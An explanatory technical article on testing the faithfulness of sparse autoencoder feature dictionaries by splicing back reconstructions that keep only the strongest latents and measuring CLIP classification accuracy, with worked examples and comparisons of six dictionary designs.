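# Measuring the faithfulness of feature dictionaries by task accuracy with only the strongest latents kept

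## What is a feature dictionary, and what would make it faithful?

A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions that researchers use to rewrite a neural network's internal state as a sum of a few parts. Ideally, each part corresponds to something recognisable, such as a dog's nose or a passage of French. Researchers use these dictionaries in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the processes inside a network as well as its outputs. They usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn the dictionary. An SAE is a small auxiliary network trained on the larger network's recorded internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. By mid-2024, researchers had applied feature dictionaries to models with billions of parameters.

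A feature dictionary can reconstruct a network's internal states closely and still miss what the network relies on. One way to check is to keep only the few strongest latents, run the rest of the network on the state rebuilt from them, and count how often it still gets its task right.

### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while a vision transformer cuts an image into patches. At every layer, the network holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token or patch. Much of the evidence about feature dictionaries and task accuracy comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of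 CLIP that cuts an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and adds one extra token, the class token, whose final state serves as the summary of the whole image. Each layer therefore has 197 activations, each 768 numbers long.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Treating each coordinate of an activation as a neuron and looking for the inputs that make it large therefore often fails to explain the activation. The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

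*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, and −1 means that only the second is. When both are present they cancel, and *h* is 0, just as when neither is present. Suppose each feature occurs independently with probability *p*. Estimating the first feature as the positive part of *h*, and the second as the positive part of −*h*, recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance. For features that occur once in a hundred inputs, that is about 99%. The best linear estimate recovers half, however rare the features are. Rare features can therefore share a number with little loss, but recovering them well takes a non-linear step. The design of the SAE relies on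 both facts.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise when features don't overlap. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both, even though the features are separate. Either way, we need to look for directions in activation space, and when features outnumber dimensions, we need more directions than there are neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

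An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation *x*, with *d* numbers, and turns it into a much longer vector *z*, with *m* numbers. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use for their baseline:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights, the two *b* terms are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the entries to zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the strength of one latent on this input, and a latent is active when its strength is above zero. The decoder then adds the active latents up again:

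$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$, the *i*-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction for latent *i*. These columns are the dictionary. The reconstruction is $\hat{x}$, and the error term is $x - \hat{x}$. Because the reconstruction is a plain sum, removing a latent means leaving out one term, so we can test a dictionary with only a handful of its latents kept.

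The dictionaries are large. Lim and colleagues expanded CLIP's 768 dimensions 64-fold, to 49,152 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Many papers call the latents "features" or "concepts". Shi and colleagues prefer the neutral word "latents" because we don't yet know whether any given dictionary's latents are the model's features.

Training needs activations but no labels. The SAE learns to keep the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ small and *z* sparse. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without some pressure towards sparsity, the SAE could copy its input without separating anything. Too much pressure destroys information. The objective doesn't include a task such as telling dog breeds apart, so training doesn't directly optimise for success at the task with few latents.

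SAE designs differ mainly in σ, the rule that decides which latents are active.

**ReLU** sets negative values to zero. The training loss adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' strengths, which pushes weak latents to zero but also shrinks those that stay active. The penalty's weight controls only indirectly how many latents stay active.

**TopK** keeps the *k* largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, but it uses as many latents for a patch of blank sky as for a patch full of objects.

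Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced **BatchTopK** in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. It keeps the *B* × *k* largest latent values across a batch of *B* activations, so *k* becomes the average number of latents kept per activation. In one of their dictionaries, some tokens received a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, so an input's latents no longer depend on the other inputs in its batch.

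The *k* in these names is a training setting. It need not equal *n*, the number of latents an experimenter later keeps in a test.

### Sparsity, reconstruction error and the loss after splicing

L0, one of three measurements found in almost every paper on SAEs, is the average number of latents active on an input before any are removed. For a TopK dictionary it is normally *k*. For other designs it has to be measured, and it varies a good deal between models. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 to 700 active latents per image patch in CLIP, against averages of 20 to 50 per token in the language model GPT-2. Keeping the same number of latents, *n*, can therefore remove a much larger share of the active latents in one dictionary than in another. Ten latents would be a fifth or more of those active on a typical GPT-2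 token, but only one to four per cent of those active on a CLIP patch.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction error on a scale that allows comparison between layers and models:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$ for every input. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than the mean. Some papers report the same or a closely related quantity as normalised mean squared error. At a fixed dictionary size, lowering L0 tends to raise FVU, so researchers usually compare dictionaries on both. Even ideal values of both would prove little on their own. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have latents for directions throughout the activation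 space and reconstruct every input with a single latent, without capturing any structure.

FVU also weights all variance equally, including variance that hardly affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents near one high-variance direction. Replacing the activation's component along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output. A second SAE, trained to preserve the model's outputs and later activations, had only two latents there.

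The third measurement, the loss after splicing, addresses this by involving the model. The experimenter runs the network up to the chosen layer, replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much worse the output becomes. For a language model, the metric is usually either the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the token that actually comes next, or the KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after the replacement.

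A common practice is to splice the reconstruction into the model, take the loss with the activation set to zero as the worst case, and report how much of the gap between that and the original loss the reconstruction closes. The 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 scores 98.2% on this scale. But zeroing the activation damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the spliced loss. It was 10% of GPT-4's, which makes the same dictionary look much worse.

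For a classifier, accuracy can be measured instead of the loss. When Lim and colleagues ran CLIP on a reconstruction with all latents kept, it correctly classified 64.82% of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The untouched model classified 68.25% correctly.

### Faithfulness and interpretability

A dictionary is faithful to the degree that it captures what the model uses to produce its outputs. It is interpretable to the degree that a person can understand its latents, for instance by identifying what the images that activate a latent most strongly have in common. People want both properties, and it is easy to mistake interpretability for faithfulness. For example, a latent that fires on every picture of a hen seems to be what the model uses to represent hens, but it may not be.

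That inference can fail because networks carry information they barely use. Shi and colleagues give an example from work by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) on single neurons that detect French text. Deleting one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The label "French text" is equally easy to understand in both models, but it doesn't reflect the fortyfold difference in effect.

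A dictionary can also be faithful without being interpretable. A dictionary made of the 768 raw neurons of a CLIP layer reconstructs every activation exactly and leaves every model output unchanged, but the neurons are as polysemantic as before. An SAE with a very weak sparsity penalty approaches the same result. Better reconstruction also does not necessarily make a dictionary more interpretable. At many sites, Gated SAEs, a variant of the ReLU design, needed about half as many active latents as the baseline for the same fidelity, but blinded human raters found the two comparably interpretable.

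Faithfulness comes in degrees. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The lowest is that some information is present in the activation. A higher level is that the reconstruction can replace the activation without changing the model's behaviour. The highest is that an account in terms of features predicts what the model will do under changes that the account was never fitted to. Splicing tests, including those that keep only a few latents, most directly test whether the reconstruction can replace the activation. A dictionary can pass them and still give a wrong account of how the model works. Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained purely to preserve the model's outputs learned different latents from different random starting points, and that the later layers computed those outputs in different ways.

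### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

To measure accuracy one needs a task with right and wrong answers, and most published curves of accuracy against the number of latents use zero-shot image classification. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that an image and its matching text receive similar vectors. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, turned this into a classifier that needs no training examples of the classes, hence "zero-shot". The experimenter puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a tabby cat" and encodes the sentence, which gives one text vector $t_c$ per class *c*. The image encoder turns the picture *I* into a vector $u(I)$, and the class with the highest cosine similarity wins:

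$$\text{prediction}(I) = \arg\max_{c}\; \frac{\langle u(I),\, t_c\rangle}{\lVert u(I)\rVert\,\lVert t_c\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Lim and colleagues combined 80 templates for every class so that the result would depend less on one choice of words. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

The set-up suits experiments on dictionaries because the text vectors stay fixed, so if an experimenter interferes only with the image encoder, any change in accuracy comes from there. It is also easy to repeat with other sets of classes. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results with restricted latents on 11 datasets, including pets, textures and satellite photographs.

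Accuracy depends only on which class is nearest to the image vector, so the vector can move a long way without changing the score if the right class stays nearest, while a small shift can cause an error between two similar breeds of dog. The dictionary's position also affects what the scores can mean, and it is often late in the network. Lim and colleagues attached theirs to the output of the 11th of 12 layers, where the image encoder has done most of its processing and the remaining layer can do little to repair a damaged activation. The test keeps only a few of the dictionary's 49,152 latents, sets the rest to zero, and checks whether the model can still tell what is in the picture.

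## How is the test run, step by step?

To run the test, an experimenter needs a trained network, a dictionary for one of its layers and a set of labelled inputs. The network and the dictionary both stay frozen throughout. For a given *n*, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on an input up to the dictionary's layer and record the activation of every token or patch.
2. Encode each activation *x* into its vector of latent strengths *z*.
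3. Rank the latents by some rule and call the first *n* of them the set *S*.
4. Set the strength of every latent outside *S* to zero and leave the rest unchanged.
5. Decode the result into a partial reconstruction.
6. Put the partial reconstruction in place of the original activation and run the remaining layers.
7. Compare the network's answer with the label.

Doing this for every test input gives the accuracy at one value of *n*. Doing it again for several values of *n* gives the keep curve. Steps 4 and 5 amount to a masked version of the decoder's sum:

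$$\hat{x}_S = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\mathbf{1}_S \odot z) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \in S} z_i\,v_i$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_S$ is the mask, a vector with a 1 for each latent in *S* and a 0 for every other latent, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The encoder computes the strengths $z_i$ before any latent is dropped, and the test doesn't refit them, even when directions overlap and other strengths would bring the partial reconstruction closer to *x*.

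When *S* contains every latent, the curve ends at the full-dictionary accuracy, which is usually somewhat below the original accuracy because the error term is missing. If *S* is empty and the experimenter replaces all the tokens, every token of every image becomes the same vector, $b_{\text{dec}}$, so the later layers cannot distinguish one image from another and the classifier gives the same answer every time. Accuracy is then no better than random guessing, and Lim and colleagues measured 0.1% on ImageNet.

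For the removal curve, the experimenter deletes the *n* top-ranked latents and keeps all the others. If $\bar{S}$ stands for the latents outside *S*, the two partial reconstructions are complementary:

$$\hat{x}_S + \hat{x}_{\bar{S}} = \hat{x} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The accuracies don't add up in the same way. If two groups of latents carry the same information, the network may classify correctly with either group alone, but if it needs both, it may fail with only one. The keep curve therefore measures whether the chosen latents are enough for the task, and the removal curve measures whether they are necessary.

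### A picture of a cat in four latents

Suppose a dictionary describes a picture of a cat on a lawn with four latents: grass at strength 10, fur at 4, ear at 3 and collar at 1. Their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, and there is no error term. The rest of the network computes two scores and answers with the higher one:

$$\text{cat} = \text{ear} + 0.2 \times \text{fur} \qquad\qquad \text{dog} = 0.5 \times \text{fur} + \text{collar}$$

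We rank the latents by strength and reconstruct the activation from the strongest one, then the strongest two, three and four. Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared length of the activation is the sum of the squared strengths, 100 + 16 + 9 + 1 = 126, and we can work out the share of this total that each partial reconstruction keeps.

| *n* | Latents kept | Squared length kept | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
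|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grass | 79.4% | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 2 | grass, fur | 92.1% | 0.8 | 2 | dog |
| 3 | grass, fur, ear | 99.2% | 3.8 | 2 | cat |
| 4 | grass, fur, ear, collar | 100% | 3.8 | 3 | cat |

The grass latent accounts for nearly four fifths of the squared length and has no effect on either score. With two latents, the reconstruction is missing less than 8% of the squared length, which is good by the usual measure, but the answer is wrong. Adding the ear latent corrects the answer, although it contributes only about 7% of the squared length. Ranking by strength favours latents that make up much of the activation, but the network's scores may depend on others.

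The removal curve for the same picture looks different. Without grass, the scores are 3.8 for cat and 3 for dog, so the answer is still cat. Without grass and fur, the two strongest latents, the scores are 3 and 1. The answer is still cat, which is correct, even though those two latents give the wrong answer by themselves. The collar changes the answer to dog only when the ear is removed too.

A published curve averages many such sequences of right and wrong answers, so it can rise smoothly even when individual pictures flip at different values of *n* or flip more than once. Exact ties are rare in a real network because $b_{\text{dec}}$ is seldom zero and usually raises the score of some class above the others. That class tends to be the default answer for a picture whose kept latents are irrelevant.

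### Deletion curves and k-sparse autoencoders

Researchers first drew curves of this kind to grade explanations of image classifiers. A common explanation is a heatmap, which scores each region of an image by how much it mattered to the classifier's decision. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes a test in which the experimenter destroys the regions one at a time and tracks the class score. The experimenter does this twice, starting once with the most relevant region and once with the least relevant. If the heatmap is good, the class score drops sharply early in the first run and stays near its original value for most of the second. The area between the two curves measures the heatmap's quality.

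The first run corresponds to a removal curve. The second is a keep curve read backwards, because the *n* most relevant regions remain after the experimenter has destroyed all the others.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used the names "deletion" and "insertion" for a similar pair of curves, which plot the probability of a class against the fraction of pixels removed or added. They wanted a test without human judgement. Until then, researchers had often checked whether a heatmap's hot spots fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, and researchers using the box would then count a correct explanation as a mistake. A person's label for a latent can mislead in the same way. Petsiuk and colleagues also had to choose what would replace the removed pixels, because an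 oval patch on a blank canvas can look like a balloon to a classifier.

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to dictionaries instead of pixels. They took activations from images of a single class, split them into a small set of concepts, and set the concepts' coordinates to zero one by one in order of importance. After each deletion, they decoded the remaining coordinates and passed the result to the rest of the network. They measured importance separately because a concept such as "grass" may be needed to describe the activation for a picture of a St Bernard without being needed to recognise the dog.

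The earlier tests compare ranking methods, while the dictionary test fixes the ranking rule and compares dictionaries. In the work on heatmaps, the pixels are given and researchers compare ways of ranking them. Fel and colleagues likewise chose one way of extracting concepts and compared eight ways of scoring their importance. In the dictionary test, a low keep curve may mean that the dictionary is poor, or that the rule picked the wrong latents from a good one. In the cat example, ranking latents by their contribution to the cat score would put the ear first, and one latent would be enough.

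The other precedent for the test is the rule of keeping the largest latents and setting the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained small autoencoders on images with only the *k* largest hidden units active for each input. TopK dictionaries use the same rule today. After training, Makhzani and Frey kept α*k* units instead, choosing α, a factor of at least 1, by trying values on held-out data. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best combination was a trained *k* of 25 with α = 3, so the classifier received 75 units. For NORB, a set of toy photographs, it was a trained *k* of 150 with α = 2, or 300 units. This was an early case of testing with a different number of latents than in training, though the number was larger, and keep curves mostly explore smaller ones.

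Makhzani and Frey then trained a new classifier on the units they had kept, and it could learn to use whatever it received. The dictionary test instead splices the partial reconstruction back into the original network, whose later layers were trained on complete activations and can't adjust to partial ones. High accuracy in this test shows that the original network can use the information in that form, whereas high accuracy from a new classifier shows only that the information is present in the latents.

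Their experiments also suggest that *n* and *k* should not be treated as interchangeable. On MNIST, autoencoders with *k* = 100 learned short, local strokes. At *k* = 40 the strokes were longer, and at *k* = 10 the units were too global to split a digit into parts. The classifier's error was 1.35% at *k* = 25 and 2.10% at *k* = 10. Keeping 10 latents of a dictionary trained with *k* = 100 would thus give 10 small fragments rather than the larger pieces learned with *k* = 10.

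The same paper gives a condition under which ranking by strength finds the right latents. Suppose an activation is exactly a sum of *k* dictionary directions of length 1, with positive strengths from $z_1$ (the largest) down to $z_k$ (the smallest). Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. An encoder that simply takes the inner product of the activation with each direction will rank the correct *k* directions first whenever

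$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}$$

For the four latents of the cat picture, this requires μ to be at most 0.0125. The example meets the condition because its directions are perpendicular. A dictionary with 49,152 directions in 768 dimensions can't meet it, because the Welch bound implies that at least two of the directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 or more in absolute value. Even if all the strengths were equal, the condition could then hold for at most 13 latents at once. The ranking may still be right when the condition fails, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and an SAE's encoder has its own weights and can learn to correct for some of the overlap. But with a large dictionary there is no guarantee that the strongest latents are the ones that make up the activation.

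### Choosing latents per token, image, class or dataset

The third step, ranking the latents, doesn't specify which inputs share a list. An experimenter can make a new list for every token or use one list for the whole test set. Several versions are called "top-*k*" or "top-*n*", but they are different tests. The table shows how much they differ for a CLIP model with 197 tokens per image and a task with 1,000 classes.

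| Scope | How the experimenter chooses the *n* latents | Different latents in use at *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Token | the strongest on each token | up to 1,970 in one image |
| Input | one list per image, pooled over its tokens | 10 in one image |
| Class | one list per class, from labelled training images | 10 in one image, up to 10,000 across the task |
| Dataset | one list from all classes pooled | 10 across the task |
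| Random | a draw that ignores the activations | 10 across the task, if drawn once |

A token-level test measures how many terms the network needs in the description of each activation. For a TopK dictionary, this means lowering *k* after training. If the trained *k* is 32, keeping 10 latents per token is the same as running the dictionary with *k* = 10, and keeping more than 32 changes nothing. An image can still have many latents in total, since each patch keeps its own. If we cut the cat picture into patches, the ear latent could be the strongest on the patches that show the ear, and it would then be kept there even at *n* = 1.

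An input-level test is stricter because all the patches of an image must share one list of kept latents. The experimenter also needs a rule for pooling each latent's strengths across the patches. Summing them would favour latents for things that are both strong and widespread, such as a lawn. Taking the maximum would give a latent for a small but vivid detail a better chance of being kept.

A class-level mask keeps the same latents for every image of a class. A photograph of a cat in a cardboard box gets the same mask as one of a cat on a lawn, and any kept latent that is inactive on an image contributes nothing. So at most *n* latents contribute to each image's result, and the actual number can be much smaller. Because the mask has to match the class of the test image, the experimenter uses the image's label to choose it before the network has given its answer.

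A dataset-level list doesn't require the label, but it makes the task much harder because ten latents have to separate all 1,000 classes, and the latents active most often across the dataset tend to represent things that many classes share. The same dictionary can therefore score low with a dataset-level list and high with class-level lists, even at the same *n*. Ten-latent accuracies from two papers are comparable only if both use the same scope.

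### The PatchSAE procedure

The best-documented version of the test on an image model uses class-level masks. Lim and colleagues developed it for PatchSAE, their dictionary for CLIP. They wanted to know what happens inside CLIP when MaPLe, a method that adds a few trained tokens to the frozen model, adapts it to a new dataset. Before comparing the original and adapted models, they had to show that the dictionary's latents affected classification, so they ran the masking experiment.

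The dictionary is a ReLU SAE trained on 2,621,440 samples from ImageNet's training images. On average, about 149 of its 49,152 latents are active per token.

To find the typical latents of a class, they count patches. A latent counts as active on a patch if its strength there exceeds a threshold τ, which they set to 0.2. If $z_i(I, p)$ is the strength of latent *i* on patch *p* of image *I*, the count for an image is

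$$a_i(I) = \sum_{p} \mathbb{1}\big[z_i(I,p) > \tau\big]$$

and the count for a class *c* adds up the counts of its training images:

$$a_i(c) = \sum_{I \in c} a_i(I)$$

The *n* latents with the largest $a_i(c)$ form the mask for class *c*.

Above the threshold, activation strength doesn't affect this ranking. A latent that barely passes 0.2 on 120 patches of lawn adds 120 to its count, while one that responds strongly to an ear on five patches adds 5. How the active patches are spread across images doesn't matter either, so a latent active on every patch of half the images scores the same as one active on half the patches of every image. Because each class is counted separately, a latent that is active on nearly everything can appear in the lists of many classes.

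Lim and colleagues then apply two kinds of mask. "On top-*k*" keeps the listed latents and sets the rest to zero, which gives a keep curve. "Off top-*k*" sets only the listed latents to zero, which gives a removal curve, so "off top-10" leaves 49,142 latents in place. Their *k* is the number of latents kept or deleted in the test, written *n* above. Their conference slides list mask sizes of 1, 2, 5, 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and all.

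The masked reconstruction replaces the output of layer 11, and CLIP then classifies the image as usual. In a footnote, the PatchSAE researchers say that they "add reconstruction score" when they make the replacement, as in earlier work at Anthropic. Researchers there altered a latent and added the error term back, so that only the intended change reached the rest of the model. However, the published PatchSAE accuracies seem to come from the reconstruction alone. With all latents kept, adding the error term back would have restored the original accuracy, but the published accuracy was more than three percentage points lower.

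Two controls accompany the class-level masks. One uses the same number of latents drawn at random, and the other uses the latents most often active across the whole dataset. The random control is weak because so few latents are active on a typical token. Ten random latents will include an active one on roughly three tokens in a hundred, so keeping only those ten preserves almost nothing and deleting them changes very little. Even a thousand random latents would include only about three active ones per token. The dataset-level control is more demanding because its latents are active on most images, so activity alone can't explain a gap between it and the class-level masks. In the experiment, the class-level masks had a large effect on accuracy, while both controls had little effect until the masks became large.

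They repeated the procedure on 11 datasets, including flowers, aircraft and satellite images. They always used the dictionary trained on ImageNet, but took the counts from each dataset's own training images. They also tried every combination of CLIP and MaPLe for supplying the counts and classifying the images. It made little difference which model supplied the counts.

The code and trained weights are public. Ecosyste.ms' *PatchSAE*, a copy of the code's documentation, includes a January 2025 note about a minor error in loading ImageNet data by class. The class counts depend on loading data this way, so anyone who reruns the ImageNet experiment should check this step first. The note doesn't establish that the error affected the published results.

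### From a check on one dictionary to a comparison of several

Wang and colleagues applied the PatchSAE procedure to rank dictionaries. They used the same CLIP model, layer, dictionary size and class-level masks, which are based on how often each latent is active. They too write *n* for the number of latents kept in the test, and they tested *n* = 1, 5, 10 and 50 as well as all 49,152 latents, averaging three runs with different random seeds. They use a capital *K* for the training setting, which was 32 for the TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries. Gao and colleagues instead use *n* for the total number of latents in the dictionary.

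Comparing dictionaries places stricter requirements on the ranking rule than testing a single dictionary does. Lim and colleagues had one dictionary and asked whether some of its latents mattered for telling classes apart. A clear difference between class-level masks and the controls is good evidence that they do, even if the ranking rule is crude. Wang and colleagues take higher accuracy at a given *n* to mean that a dictionary has learned better concepts. This requires the ranking rule to treat all the dictionaries alike, and a count of active patches may not do so.

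Their design replaces the SAE's usual activation function with sparsemax, which makes the strengths on each token add up to 1, so at most four latents per token could exceed PatchSAE's threshold of 0.2. A ReLU dictionary has no such limit, and dozens of its latents might exceed the threshold on the same token. Using the same threshold for both would therefore count only the dominant latents in the sparsemax dictionary but include many minor ones in the ReLU dictionary. Lowering the threshold to zero would treat the two designs more evenly, but a latent's weakest activation would then count as much as its strongest.

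## What do the curves measured on image models show?

Lim and colleagues measured a keep curve for PatchSAE on ImageNet. Accuracy was 0.1% with no latents and 64.82% with all of them, compared with an original accuracy of 68.25%. Between those endpoints, accuracy depends heavily on which latents the experimenter keeps.

With class-level masks, accuracy rose as more latents were kept and fell as more were deleted. The random and dataset-level controls had little effect until the masks were large. Lim and colleagues concluded that some latents carry information that separates the classes, and that counting active patches class by class is a good way to find them.

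Part of the gap between the class-level masks and the dataset-level control may arise because only the class-level masks use an image's true class to select the list.

The full dictionary lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, but this drop doesn't show up in CLIP's training loss, which is low when each image's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions. The loss improved slightly, from 1.962 for the original model to 1.885 with the reconstruction spliced in.

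### The same latents in CLIP and in MaPLe

MaPLe only adds trained tokens to a frozen CLIP, so the same dictionary can work for both models. Lim and colleagues split each dataset's classes in half. They used MaPLe tokens trained on a few labelled images of each class in the first half, and tested the two halves separately.

MaPLe consistently scored higher than CLIP from the same number of latents. This is expected, because its original accuracy is also higher on the classes it was adapted to. Each class's list of top latents changed little, which is more informative. On the first half of the flower classes, MaPLe raised the original accuracy from 56.3% to 88.1%, yet an average of 10.8 latents per class ranked high in both models and only about 0.01 moved from low to high. For the king protea, the class counts in the two models had a correlation of 0.99. MaPLe classified this flower correctly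 and CLIP misclassified it, although both used the same top latents.

Lim and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in accuracy to new links between the class names and latents that CLIP already had. The main exception was EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs, where accuracy rose from 42.6% to 73.1%. For each EuroSAT class, an average of 6.9 latents ranked high in both models, 4.1 moved up and 0.5 moved down.

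A dictionary can pass on the information needed to recognise a king protea and still score badly, because the rest of CLIP doesn't connect that information to the right name. Low accuracy at a given *n* on any keep curve may therefore reflect the classifier as well as the dictionary. MaPLe's advantage also depends on the classes in its training examples. On the second half of the car classes, its original accuracy was 60.6%, below CLIP's 66.5%.

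### Six dictionaries under the same test

Lim and colleagues showed their keep curves as charts. Wang and colleagues gave the fullest set of numbers, comparing six dictionaries on 11 datasets. Three are the ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK designs. Two more modify ReLU. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is, and JumpReLU sets a latent to zero when its strength is below a learned threshold. The sixth is their own sparsemax dictionary.

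The sparsemax dictionary borrows the attention mechanism of transformers. Each latent has a learned concept vector, and the encoder scores the latent by comparing a projection of the activation with a projection of that vector. A further projection of the same vector gives the latent's direction in the decoder. Sparsemax then turns the scores $s_i$ into strengths:

$$z_i = \max(s_i - \theta,\, 0), \qquad \text{with } \theta \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i z_i = 1$$

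Scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 give θ = 0.4 and strengths of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the first score were 2.0, θ would be 1 and only the first latent would stay active. The number of active latents therefore varies by activation, from few when one score is far above the rest to more when many scores are similar. Training needs neither a sparsity penalty nor a fixed *k*. On ImageNet, the dictionary used 24 latents on average.

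The table gives ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, for three of the six dictionaries.

| Dictionary | *n* = 1 | *n* = 5 | *n* = 10 | *n* = 50 | All latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.1 | 15.8 | 22.2 | 34.9 | 63.7 |
| BatchTopK | 1.6 | 15.6 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 61.1 |
| Sparsemax | 10.9 | 33.5 | 42.1 | 59.9 | 65.1 |
| Original accuracy | | | | | 67.3 |

With all latents kept, the ReLU dictionary retains about 95% of the original accuracy, about the same as Lim and colleagues found. The three dictionaries in the table are then within four points of each other, but they differ far more when few latents are kept. At *n* = 50, the ReLU dictionary is 25 points behind sparsemax.

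The ranking also changes with *n*. ReLU and BatchTopK are level at *n* = 5 and almost 24 points apart at *n* = 50. At *n* = 10, JumpReLU (35.0%), Gated (35.5%) and TopK (32.6%) all beat BatchTopK, which overtakes them by *n* = 50. If a paper reported only one value of *n*, its ranking of these five designs could be quite different depending on the value.

Sparsemax has the highest accuracy in 49 of the 55 comparisons, which cover 11 datasets at five values of *n*. Its lead is large only when very few latents are kept. On average, it beats BatchTopK by 10.8 points at *n* = 1, by 6.0 at *n* = 10 and by 1.1 at *n* = 50. The tables don't give the spread across runs, so the lead at *n* = 50 may be no more than noise.

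Wang and colleagues also tested the two changes in their design separately. At *n* = 10 on ImageNet, an ordinary ReLU dictionary scored 22.2%. Adding the attention architecture, which shares concept vectors between the encoder and the decoder, raised this to 24.1% with ReLU still in place. Using sparsemax in an ordinary encoder raised it to 39.7%, and the two changes together raised it to 42.1%. Most of the gain therefore comes from sparsemax, the rule that decides which latents are active.

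The choice of *k* in training can matter as much as the choice of design. Wang and colleagues retrained the TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries with *k* = 24, the average that sparsemax had arrived at, and compared them on Food101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes. For TopK, the lower *k* raised accuracy at *n* = 10 from 30.2% to 42.9% but lowered full-dictionary accuracy from 55.0% to 47.7%. For BatchTopK, accuracy at *n* = 10 barely changed, from 49.0% to 49.5%. The 12.7-point change for TopK is larger than many of the gaps between designs, so a comparison at a single *k* is weak evidence of which design is better in general.

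The retrained TopK dictionary scored 0.99% at *n* = 1. This is 1/101, the accuracy a classifier would get on equally sized classes by naming the same dish every time. With only one latent kept, CLIP seems to have given the same default answer for every image.

### Food and pets against aircraft and cars

The number of latents needed varies at least as much between tasks as between dictionaries. The table's middle columns give accuracies for the sparsemax dictionary, and the last column gives the range across all six dictionaries.

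| Dataset | Original accuracy | Sparsemax, *n* = 10 | Sparsemax, *n* = 50 | Share of original accuracy at *n* = 50, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 83.5% | 67.9% | 77.4% | 85–95% |
| Dishes (Food101) | 83.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% | 68–84% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 66.3% | 48.5% | 57.0% | 68–86% |
| Aircraft models | 23.1% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 32–47% |
| Car models | 32.0% | 9.3% | 13.2% | 22–41% |

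With every dictionary, 50 latents recover most of the accuracy on food but less than half of it on aircraft and cars. On textures and satellite photographs, the best dictionaries give higher accuracy with 50 latents than the unmodified model does.

The training data may explain why the shares are lower for aircraft and cars than for pets. Fine differences between classes don't explain the gap alone, since breeds of dog and cat also differ only in fine details. Wang and colleagues trained every dictionary on ImageNet, which contains more than a hundred breeds of dog but no comparable range of aircraft or cars. That training is much more likely to produce latents that separate a beagle from a basset hound than latents that separate two versions of the same airliner.

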